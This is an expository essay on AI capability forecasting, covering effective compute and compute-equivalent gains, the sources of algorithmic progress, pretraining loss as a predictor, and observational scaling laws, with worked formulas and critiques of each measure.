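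For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's demands whether the model would answer correctly. They scored the predictions with AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The program reached 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on whole benchmarks it hadn't seen. Using the model's average score as the prediction for every question gives only 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish between questions.

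The comparison with 0.5 is a little unfair to the single-quantity view, which allows some questions to be harder than others. A fairer baseline would assign one ability to each model and one difficulty to each question. The program also learned about each model separately, using the demands of the questions, so its success mainly shows that knowing what a question requires helps predict the result. Two models could have the same overall strength and fail on exactly the same questions, and the program would predict both equally well.

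It is also unclear how many of the 18 scales are needed for the predictions. In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that six scales gave comparably good predictions, but in the published version, no subset came close to the full set.

The findings on how abilities differ between models support the profile view more strongly. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. But models that write out a chain of reasoning, even small ones, were much better at logic, picking out relevant information and answering questions about what other people think. If different training methods raise different abilities, developers can change a model's relative strengths as well as its overall level of ability.

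### Whether the gaps close

Defenders of the single-quantity view can reply that today's weaknesses are temporary. Morris and colleagues expect AI capabilities to stay uneven, but they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked.

There is evidence that weak abilities are catching up. GPT-4 scored zero in four of the areas that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, and GPT-5 in only one. GPT-6 Astra did far better than its predecessor on the questions about everyday scenes. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly all levels of the ARC games, which are novel puzzles of a kind that models used to do badly on.

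GPT-6 Astra still scores about 40 points below people on the everyday scenes. The standard deviation across the ten areas rose from 26.9 to 31.3 percentage points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because three areas didn't improve while others gained up to 70 points. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work by Zhou and colleagues, also reports that newer models are generally better than older ones, but not consistently across all abilities.

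Tests can make a model's abilities look more or less uneven than they are. Researchers prefer questions that models still fail, which exaggerates the gaps between abilities. On fixed tests, scores for strong abilities reach the maximum, so weaker abilities then appear to catch up.

A model can also overcome all its weaknesses without becoming any smoother. In the example with three tasks, a model at level 2 would score 4, 2 and 0. It would be at least as good as the average person at everything, but the gaps between its abilities would be as large as before. (If the scores were clipped at 3, the index would fall from 1.63 to 1.25, although none of those gaps had changed.)

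This matters for forecasts about jobs. Morris and colleagues suggest that very jagged systems are more likely to complement workers, who can take over where the AI is weak, while smoother systems may suddenly replace workers once the AI is cheap enough. They have not tested this idea, and the index alone couldn't show whether it is right, because the weak model and the one at level 2 are equally jagged before clipping, but only the weak one is worse than the average worker at any task.

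## Effective compute as a one-dimensional index of progress

Benchmark indices and ability profiles start from test scores, but some forecasters instead try to reduce what goes into a model to one number. Training compute alone is an incomplete measure because developers have learned to get more out of each operation. **Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If a developer uses 10 times as much training compute as last year, and new methods make each operation as useful as 3 of the old ones, effective compute has risen 10 × 3 = 30 times. The new model should be as good as one trained by last year's methods with 30 times the compute.

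The factor of 3 is a **compute-equivalent gain**. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out four steps for measuring it:

1. Train a model with compute $C$ by the old method, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute and the improvement, and measure its performance.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that the old method would need to match the improved model.
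4. The gain is $C'/C$.

Suppose a model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP scores 50%, and a new technique raises this to 60%. If the old method would need $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to reach 60%, the technique's gain is 3, equivalent to tripling the training compute. Researchers can then compare techniques whose effects are measured in different units, such as one that raises a mathematics score and one that lowers the error in predicting text.

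### Parallel lines

Multiplying compute by the gain from an improvement gives a single meaningful number only under three assumptions. Capability must rise with one input, training compute. The improvement's multiplier must be the same at every scale, from a student's experiment to the largest training run. It must also be the same on every task.

A graph makes the assumption about scale easier to see. Put training compute along the bottom, with each step to the right a tenfold increase, and capability up the side. The old method gives a rising line. An improvement with a gain of 3 at every scale moves the whole line to the left by the same distance, so the old and new lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the horizontal distance between them grows towards the top, and so does the gain:

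| Capability | Compute, old method | New method, parallel line | New method, steeper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $3 \times 10^{20}$ | $10^{20}$ (gain 3) | $10^{20}$ (gain 3) |
| Middle | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | $10^{21}$ (gain 3) | $3 \times 10^{20}$ (gain 10) |
| High | $3 \times 10^{22}$ | $10^{22}$ (gain 3) | $10^{21}$ (gain 30) |

With the steeper line, nobody can say how much better the new method is without saying at what level of capability.

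### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient in their use of training compute between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the innovations responsible.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments in which researchers undo one innovation at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same error. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. A better way of normalising the signals inside the network reduced it by a factor of 1.87, a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) by 1.67, and a better way of encoding word order by 1.44. Altogether, the experiments accounted for less than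 a 10-fold gain in efficiency. Adding other papers' estimates for innovations they couldn't test still left the total under 100-fold.

The gains also did not multiply. Based on their separate results, four of the changes together should have made a model 3.55 times as efficient, but a model with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so anyone judging by the swap would overestimate how much engines have improved. Calculating effective compute by multiplying separate gains risks the same mistake.

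Most of the missing efficiency seems to come from a steeper line. The **Transformer**, introduced in 2017 and used by nearly all current language models, replaced an older network design called the **LSTM**. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the removable part of the error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

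In terms of the scaling law $L = E + aC^{-b}$, the exponent $b$ was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the compute that the older design needs gives

$$\text{gain} \propto C^{\,b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{old}} - 1}$$

where $C$ is the compute of the newer design. If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. With the measured exponents, the gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 each time the Transformer's compute rises tenfold.

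The second innovation that gained value with scale was a 2022 finding that developers should increase model size and training data together. Developers had been following advice from 2020 to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, which worked nearly as well at modest scales but much worse at large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that everything they studied produced a combined 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels, and they attribute 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) to these two innovations. Their total is smaller than the earlier figure of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

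The figure of 3,360 comes from a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and at 40 training tokens per parameter its training took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, about 65,000 times as much compute. They also recalculated the total with the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller than they measured. It ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the line stays fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP, which is within the range of the experiments, and from 17 to 2.16 million if only the exponent changes.

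The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. At 2017 compute levels, the lines imply a gain of about 77 from the Transformer. The 2024 study estimated a gain of 60 from the same change, and another group estimated 20 to 50 at around $10^{19}$ FLOP. Nobody has a comparable check at the scale of a frontier model, because no company would pay to train an LSTM that large.

### Progress relative to what?

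When an algorithm's gain grows with compute, it is hard to measure how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose a company trains the same Transformer design with 10 times as much compute every year. Its effective compute rises 10 times when measured against last year's Transformer, but about 24 times when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 2.4. That extra factor would count as algorithmic progress even though the algorithm had not changed.

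Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example using **mixture-of-experts** Transformers, which use only part of the network to process each token. They assume that this design is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any scale. If the compute used to train such models grows at its historical rate, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not grow relative to an ordinary Transformer.

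The zero may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the mixture-of-experts gain was larger at larger scales, with estimates of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20 at $10^{20}$. But that would only change the two rates. They would still disagree, and a forecaster would still have to choose between them.

The measured efficiency gain also depends on the direction of the comparison. The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that people often confuse the extra compute old algorithms need to match new ones with the compute new algorithms save when they match old ones. These are equal only if the lines are parallel. On the curves Gundlach and colleagues fitted, an LSTM would need nearly 40 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with $10^{17}$ FLOP, but a Transformer would need only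 about 14 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with $10^{17}$ FLOP.

The same post shows that the choice of target can matter just as much. In data on image recognition, the time for the required compute to halve varied about tenfold, depending on how accurate the model had to be.

### A different gain on every test

Davidson and colleagues collected the main evidence about tasks in 2023, using published results for models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation to study improvements that developers make after pretraining. Those models are long out of date, but the results still clearly illustrate how much a gain can vary between tests.

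Google's Minerva is the most striking case. Its developers took a general language model, PaLM, and trained it further on scientific and mathematical papers, taking care to preserve the formulas that ordinary text cleaning removes. Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains from the further training:

| Test | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 |
| OCWCourses (university course problems) | 67 |
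| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 5 |

Minerva's effective compute differs greatly between two mathematics tests. If PaLM had used $10^{24}$ FLOP, Minerva's effective compute would have been $1.7 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP on MATH and $5 \times 10^{24}$ on GSM8K. Davidson and colleagues call some of their estimates implausibly high, because they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The raw results, which don't depend on that assumption, also show a large difference. On MATH, a Minerva model with 8 billion parameters beat a PaLM model with 540 billion, which implies a more than 67-fold gain. On GSM8K, a Minerva model with 62 billion did slightly worse than the same PaLM model, which implies a less than 9-fold gain.

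Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain of more than 20 on questions of fact and arithmetic. It had no significant gain in translation, although one of its tools was a translator. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900 when people judged how well it followed them, but no gain on many standard language tests. The 3,900 figure overstates the technique's benefit, because OpenAI had trained the model to please such judges.

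The gain from some improvements can't be calculated. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and synthesised chemicals. A language model alone can't do this, however much compute its developer uses to train it, so there is no $C'$ to put in the formula. In a short post on the Alignment Forum, Thomas Larsen describes a similar problem with designs that stop improving with more compute. If LSTMs level off on some test, a Transformer that does only slightly better could have a gain of a million.

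### Inference compute as a second input

Many of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed use more inference compute. Performance then depends on two inputs:

$$\text{performance} = f(C, I)$$

where $C$ is training compute and $I$ is inference compute. The graph with two lines becomes a surface, and a developer can reach the same height on it with a large $C$ and a small $I$ or the reverse.

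AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, illustrates the trade between training and inference compute. It wrote many candidate programs for each problem and submitted up to ten of them. A version with 300 million parameters and a million candidates per problem outperformed one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand candidates. The larger version had used about 100 times as much training compute, so in this case generating 1,000 times as many candidates more than made up for the difference.

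Minerva's results suggest that that exchange rate doesn't hold everywhere, which would prevent researchers from converting inference compute into training compute and going back to one number. Minerva's developers also tried majority voting, in which the model answers the same question many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that voting raised the gain on OCWCourses from 67 to 2,400 but the gain on GSM8K only from 5 to 6.

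This matters more for today's reasoning models than for the models of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but at substantially higher inference cost. A claim about effective compute therefore needs to specify an inference budget, and which of two models ranks higher can depend on that budget. For example, if one model scores 50% with brief reasoning and 60% with long reasoning, and another scores 45% and 70%, the first is better only for a user who wants quick answers.

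### How fast does software improve?

Despite these problems, many forecasts depend on an estimate of **software progress**, the yearly rate at which better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. This rate is a central input to models of how AI might speed up its own development. Ho surveyed the published estimates in a newsletter for Epoch AI and found that they range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error. His best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, though he says this guess could easily change.

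One common method is to find models with similar capability and measure how quickly the compute used to train them falls. There are few such models, so chance differences between companies can dominate the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, used about a fifth of the training compute and performed about as well. If that rate continued for a year, the improvement would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million times. Ho treats such cases as outliers.

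The other method is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once, which makes the answer depend on the model's assumptions. In their work on the capabilities index, Ho and colleagues assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the slope of the line, and $b$ rises as software improves. Everyone's line has the same $k$, so the lines are parallel by assumption. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the data to test this. Their central estimate was a sixfold improvement a year, using the average slope of three families of Meta's Llama models. The slope from Llama 2 alone gave 4 times a year, and the shallower slope from Llama 3.1 gave 20, because the less that extra compute explains, the more of the progress the method attributes to software.

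Ho argues that most of this progress may have come from data rather than algorithms. Progress of 10 times a year would add up to a millionfold gain over the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he doesn't think the two models' algorithms differ nearly enough to explain that. Drawing on Beren Millidge's essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, he points to the billions of dollars that AI companies spend on data and to the move from raw web pages to heavily filtered and synthetic text. Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a stronger one's outputs, also makes the small model's training compute look lower than it was, because researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. But Ho isn't convinced that data explains everything, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast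 progress.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. A model with both the 2025 recipe and the 2025 data improved on the 2019 pair by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold in total, well short of the 44-fold product of the separate gains.

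This is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes at small scale. Patel and Han doubt that this result carries over to frontier models. They suggest that large models have enough spare capacity to learn from poor text without much harm, and that better recipes mainly helped by making very large training runs possible. Their rate of 1.57 is well below Ho's guess of 10, but they left out synthetic data and all post-training.

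If data is the main source of progress, it is harder to defend the assumption that a gain is the same on every task, because developers choose data with particular tasks in mind. Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. By this measure the Pile, a collection that includes program code, patents and legal opinions, was worse than a much smaller set of web pages from the year before. Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different multipliers.

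### Comparing similar models

The best defence of effective compute is that people mostly need it to compare similar models a year or two apart. Over a short range, the gap between two lines with slightly different slopes changes little. Gundlach and colleagues provide some support for this by comparing a modern Transformer with a "retro" one that lacks the main improvements made since 2017. The exponents were 0.093 and 0.089, so the gain grows by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the gain over the LSTM more than doubles. If a developer reports that this year's model has 30 times the effective compute of last year's, scale will add little error to that figure, provided that both are Transformers with similar training.

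But similar design isn't enough if training after pretraining has changed. The nearly parallel lines describe the error in predicting text, and nobody has drawn comparable ones for the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Forethought thinks the benefits of reinforcement learning probably grow with scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before there is anything to reinforce, but calls the matter "deeply uncertain". Two versions of a model released six months apart may have nearly the same pretraining and very different reinforcement learning.

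Larsen objects that people who use the term "effective compute", including AI companies in their safety policies, rarely say which benchmark, scale and baseline they mean. He would drop the term and use benchmark scores instead, for example by running a full set of safety tests whenever a model gains 5% on some simple benchmark. Using percentages brings back the problem of units. Still, anyone can check a score on a named benchmark, unlike a claim about effective compute with no stated baseline.

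Effective compute supports only the ordering claim of the four claims about a single quantity, and only among models with similar training. Among these models, the one with more effective compute will usually be better at most tasks. The measurement claim fails because the size of a step depends on the reference algorithm, the target and the test. The prediction claim fails once training methods differ, as Minerva's results on two mathematics tests show.

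Effective compute also can't be the common cause that the causal claim requires, because it is a comparison with an imaginary model trained by other methods, not a property of the model itself. Ordinary training compute is a more plausible candidate, since extra pretraining tends to help on a wide range of tasks, as Davidson and colleagues note. The other improvements counted in effective compute often help on a much narrower range.

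## Pretraining loss and low-dimensional capability spaces as predictors

Effective compute is a measure of what goes into a model. A forecaster can also start from what the model has learned, and the most direct measure of that is how well it predicts text. **Pretraining loss** is a model's average error in predicting the next token, measured on text held out from training:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

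Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "black cat" and each word is one token. A model that gives "black" a probability of 1/2 and then gives "cat" 1/8 has errors of 1 bit and 3 bits, so its loss is 2 bits. (Researchers usually take natural logarithms, which would make it 1.39.)

A model that gives both words a probability of 1/4 also has a loss of 2 bits, although it is worse at the first word and better at the second. Loss is an average, so it can hide differences between models just as an average of benchmark scores can.

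### The equal-loss hypothesis

The **equal-loss hypothesis** is that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, regardless of their size or training length. If it is true, knowing a model's parameter count doesn't help predict its abilities once its loss is known.

The best-known evidence that pretraining loss predicts test performance comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. All the models had the same design and the same **tokeniser**, the program that cuts text into tokens. Du and colleagues tested them on twelve sets of questions, from trivia to school mathematics, and plotted each score against loss. On each test, models of different sizes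 fell on the same curve. A small model with long training did about as well as a large one with short training if their losses matched.

On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were harder exams and mathematical word problems, models of every size scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. A model's loss alone was enough to place it on all twelve curves, but someone who had seen only models with losses above 2.2 could not have predicted the rise in exam scores.

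Loss also measures compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text losslessly, by giving short codes to the tokens the model expects and long codes to the ones it doesn't. The compressed text takes up about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, measured in bits. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2024) compared 31 public models from different companies, with different data, tokenisers and designs. The number of bits a model needed per character of text correlated at −0.93 with its average score on 12 benchmarks, and a straight line typically predicted that average to within about 3 percentage points. Only the 19 general-purpose models were tested on every kind of benchmark, so the sample behind this result is fairly small.

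Huang and colleagues used web pages to predict general knowledge scores, program code to predict coding scores, and academic papers to predict mathematics scores. The correlations were much weaker when they tried to predict mathematics scores from web pages, or knowledge scores from code. The overall averages fit the single-quantity view well, but forecasting mathematics scores needs the loss on mathematical text.

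### Tokenisers and texts

Losses per token are not comparable between models with different tokenisers. Suppose one model splits a 12-character phrase into three tokens and needs 2 bits for each, and another splits it into four tokens and needs 1.6 bits for each. The second model has the lower loss per token, but it needs 6.4 bits for the whole phrase, while the first needs 6. Huang and colleagues therefore measured bits per character, which in this example would be 0.50 for the first model and 0.53 for the second.

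The choice of text is harder to deal with. Some text is easier to predict, so a developer who trains and tests a model on repetitive text will report a lower loss than one who uses poetry. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different training collections can't be compared directly, and suggest measuring all models on one public text.

The choice of text used to measure loss can change the result. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models that another group had trained on one of two public collections, C4 or RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, models trained on either collection did equally well on a common-sense test at a given loss. When it was measured on program code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better at a given loss. On a test of questions about conversations, RedPajama looked like the better collection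 when loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked better when it was measured on code. Changing the text did not change the models or their test scores. A loss therefore depends on how much of each kind of text the researcher includes, just as an index depends on its mix of benchmarks.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *LLMs on the Line*. They found that the pretraining data determines how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on other texts and tasks. Model size, tokeniser and even large differences in design usually mattered little. This suggests that the equal-loss hypothesis is roughly right among models trained on the same data, as in the experiments by Du and colleagues. It is much less safe to assume for models from competing companies, which choose their data differently and rarely disclose it.

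### Equal loss, different results

Even with the same data, equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models on artificial languages, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Liu and colleagues trained one model normally and another of the same size with an extra objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks. They then tested how much each had learned about the structure of the sentences:

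| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of exact probabilities had the lowest possible loss but the worst results, because it stored correct predictions and had no useful internal representation of the sentences. Larger models also scored 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points higher than smaller models with nearly the same loss.

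Du and colleagues reply that these models were close to the minimum possible loss, while large language models are usually far from it. They also note that Liu and colleagues trained their models further on each task, whereas Du and colleagues only prompted theirs. These are fair reasons to doubt that the effect is large in practice. But the hypothesis still fails as a general law, because models with the same loss, data and design differed by seven points.

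Liu and colleagues suggested that the better models were "flatter", meaning that small changes to their parameters raised the loss less. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this idea on language models after further training and found that flatness did not reliably help rank models with equal loss.

Some ordinary language models are counterexamples too. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide 64-layer model with a narrow 256-layer one. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on later tests.

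### How often scores follow a formula

A **downstream scaling law** is a formula that predicts a score on some task from pretraining loss. A common form is

$$\text{score} = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

where researchers estimate $a$, $b$ and $c$ from small models and then use the formula to forecast the scores of larger ones. Lourie and colleagues checked 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, followed such a formula closely. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend at all.

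The pattern also depended on who ran the experiment. A second group's study included ten of the same tasks, and three of them showed visibly different trends from those in the first study. On one common-sense test, the first group's scores went up and down, while the second group's followed a clean curve. The two groups had trained somewhat different models and used different numbers of answer choices.

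The 39% figure is stronger evidence against easy forecasting than against the equal-loss hypothesis. If scores on a task jump at a loss of 2.2, the formula will fail even if all models with equal loss get equal scores. Lourie himself still relies on a version of the hypothesis. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier 39% but assumes that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their losses match, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance".

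### Loss before and after post-training

Huang and colleagues left out post-trained models, which are the ones people mostly use. A model tuned to answer questions no longer predicts arbitrary text well, so its loss on such text is a weaker indicator of its ability. A forecaster can still ask whether a model's loss before post-training predicts its ability afterwards.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained models on human chess games, taught them to write out their reasoning, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss predicted how often the finished models succeeded on the first try. But even in this narrow field, a forecast also needed the amount of compute spent on reinforcement learning, and each increase in that compute helped more when the model had seen more games in pretraining.

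Results on reasoning in ordinary language are less consistent. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes three versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Their pretraining losses were 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706. After further training on reasoning problems, the two versions with higher losses did noticeably better than the one with the lowest, although lower loss tended to go with better results across the whole study. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) cites five other studies in which a better next-token predictor did not always make a better model after post-training.

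Some researchers handle this by tracking several losses. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures loss on the new task, on earlier post-training data and on general text, because a model can improve on one of these and get worse on another. To justify using loss, the paper cites the finding that models with matched losses perform equally well. It treats each loss as a good measure of ability on its own kind of text, and uses three because no single one covers everything a user might want.

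### A shrinking gap in loss

Even where loss ranks models correctly, the size of a gap in loss is hard to interpret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considers two hypothetical developers, one who spends more on training every year and one whose budget stays fixed, who both benefit from better chips and algorithms. According to the usual scaling law, their models' losses approach the same floor, so the gap eventually shrinks to almost nothing. That small gap does not by itself show that the cheaper model has caught up in capability.

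Whether it has depends on what users need. Suppose that a correct answer takes $T$ tokens, and that the model gets each one right with probability $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is now only the removable part of the loss, in natural logarithms. Treating the tokens as independent gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \left(e^{-L}\right)^T = e^{-LT}$$

For ten-token answers, removable losses of 0.01 and 0.005 give accuracies of about 90.5% and 95.1%. If both losses fall to a tenth of those values, the accuracies become 99.0% and 99.5%. The gap shrinks from 4.6 points to 0.5, but the better model still makes half as many mistakes as the other. In the scenario Fogelson and colleagues describe, the ratio between the two developers' error rates keeps growing in the richer developer's favor, because the gap in compute keeps growing.

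Someone who checks every answer may stop noticing the difference between the two models, but that difference could determine whether a job with thousands of unchecked steps gets done. The calculation is idealised because mistakes in real answers are not independent, but it shows that loss doesn't have the equal units that the measurement claim requires.

### Observational scaling laws

Outsiders can't usually calculate the loss of a closed model, because they would need its exact probabilities for each token. Benchmark scores are public, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used them to predict performance without training any models. Their method places each model in a **capability space**, a small number of dimensions extracted from benchmark scores. It has three steps:

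1. **Extract the dimensions.** Ruan and colleagues collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 pretrained models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer built in the same way, such as Llama 2. They then calculated principal components and kept three, so each model $m$ has three coordinates, $S_m$.
2. **Relate the dimensions to compute.** Within each family $f$, the coordinates rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute: $S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$. Families differ in $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, which describe how efficiently they turn compute into each capability.
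3. **Predict a new task.** The expected score is $\sigma(\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic curve and $\beta$ holds one weight for each dimension. Ruan and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones.

The first component, an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and all three components together accounted for about 97%. The second put more weight on mathematics and coding, and the third put weight mainly on programming.

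The predictions did well on tasks such as unscrambling words, where researchers had thought ability appeared suddenly and unpredictably. They were much more accurate than predictions from training compute. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the curves still held. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing models, because they could not adjust the published curves to fit the newer models.

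Ruan and colleagues made similar predictions for agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row. They held out the best tenth of the models on each of two agent benchmarks and fitted the curve to the rest. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other, and each scored more than 10 points above the models used for the fit. They call the predictions accurate. That is impressive for a method that used only simple tests, such as school mathematics and short programs, but three predictions about two models are a very small sample. Programming scores had a large weight in the predictions for both benchmarks, so a model's coding ability predicted its performance as an agent better than its overall average alone would have.

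### What three dimensions concede

Defenders of the single-quantity view can point out that one component captured nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores among models that included coding specialists. Three components captured nearly all the variation in the eight scores, which would be surprising if the benchmarks measured eight separate abilities.

But the first component doesn't capture all the structure, because the second and third are more than noise. Together they account for about 17% of the total variation, compared with the roughly 6% expected if the 20% left over from the first component were spread evenly across the other seven.

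The extra dimensions also make the conversion from capability back to compute depend on the task. Ruan and colleagues express a model's strength as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it, a form of effective compute. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute raises a Llama 2 model by 1 unit on a general dimension and 0.5 on a programming dimension, and that a coding model is 1 unit above a certain Llama 2 model on both. To match the coding model, the Llama 2 model would need 10 times as much compute on a task that depends only on the general dimension, 100 times as much on one that depends only on programming, and about 22 times as much on one that weights the two equally. With only one dimension, the multiple would be the same for every task.

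Kearns objects that the main component is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, and that principal components also absorb errors in the scores. Kearns built an alternative statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some allowance for error. It predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method. If Kearns is right, much of what looks like general ability in these older AI models reflects differences in their size.

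### Tests on newer models

Ruan and colleagues studied models that came before today's reasoning models, whose training relies much more on reinforcement learning. In the most relevant large sample, from Zhu in July 2026, a single average predicted hidden scores on work-related benchmarks well, and three factors predicted them at best slightly better.

*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) tested six recent AI systems on 18 physical tasks and measured how far each improved over repeated rounds. Ranking the systems by a plain average of four public capability measures gave the same order as ranking them by their best results. For each of the 15 pairs of systems, the paper also predicted which would reach a certain level first, using only data from the other four systems, and every prediction was right. With so few systems, this could partly be luck, and predicting the order is easier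 than predicting the scores. Still, the results fit the ordering claim, and they come from tasks far from the usual benchmarks.

Longer forecasts need stronger assumptions. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) uses the method to forecast how useful future models will be for simulating people's answers in social science. The paper acknowledges that this assumes capabilities will keep rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, and that the link between public benchmarks and the new task will stay the same for models trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

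Post-training could break that link, because developers can raise a benchmark score without raising the ability it is meant to measure. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on the test tasks can make performance look more predictable. The paper therefore groups models by pretraining compute and estimates the best scores that post-training can achieve at each level, rather than the average. A regulator can use such an estimate to judge roughly how good a model with a given amount of pretraining compute could become at a task, but a particular model may fall well short of it.

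## Specialised and distilled models

Capability forecasts based on training compute can fail badly for a small model that learned from a stronger one, and for a model trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of language.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the **student**, on the outputs of a stronger one, the **teacher**. In ordinary pretraining, the only target at each position is the token that actually comes next. In the classic form of distillation, the target is the teacher's full list of probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%, so the student learns the answer and also which wrong answer is the most tempting. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, combine the two targets in one objective. Without two technical adjustments, it is

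$$\text{loss} = (1-\lambda)\,\bigl(-\log q(x)\bigr) + \lambda\,\Bigl(-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)\Bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the actual next token, $q$ the student's probabilities, $p$ the teacher's, and $\lambda$ the weight on the teacher. The sum runs over every possible token $a$. The second part is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

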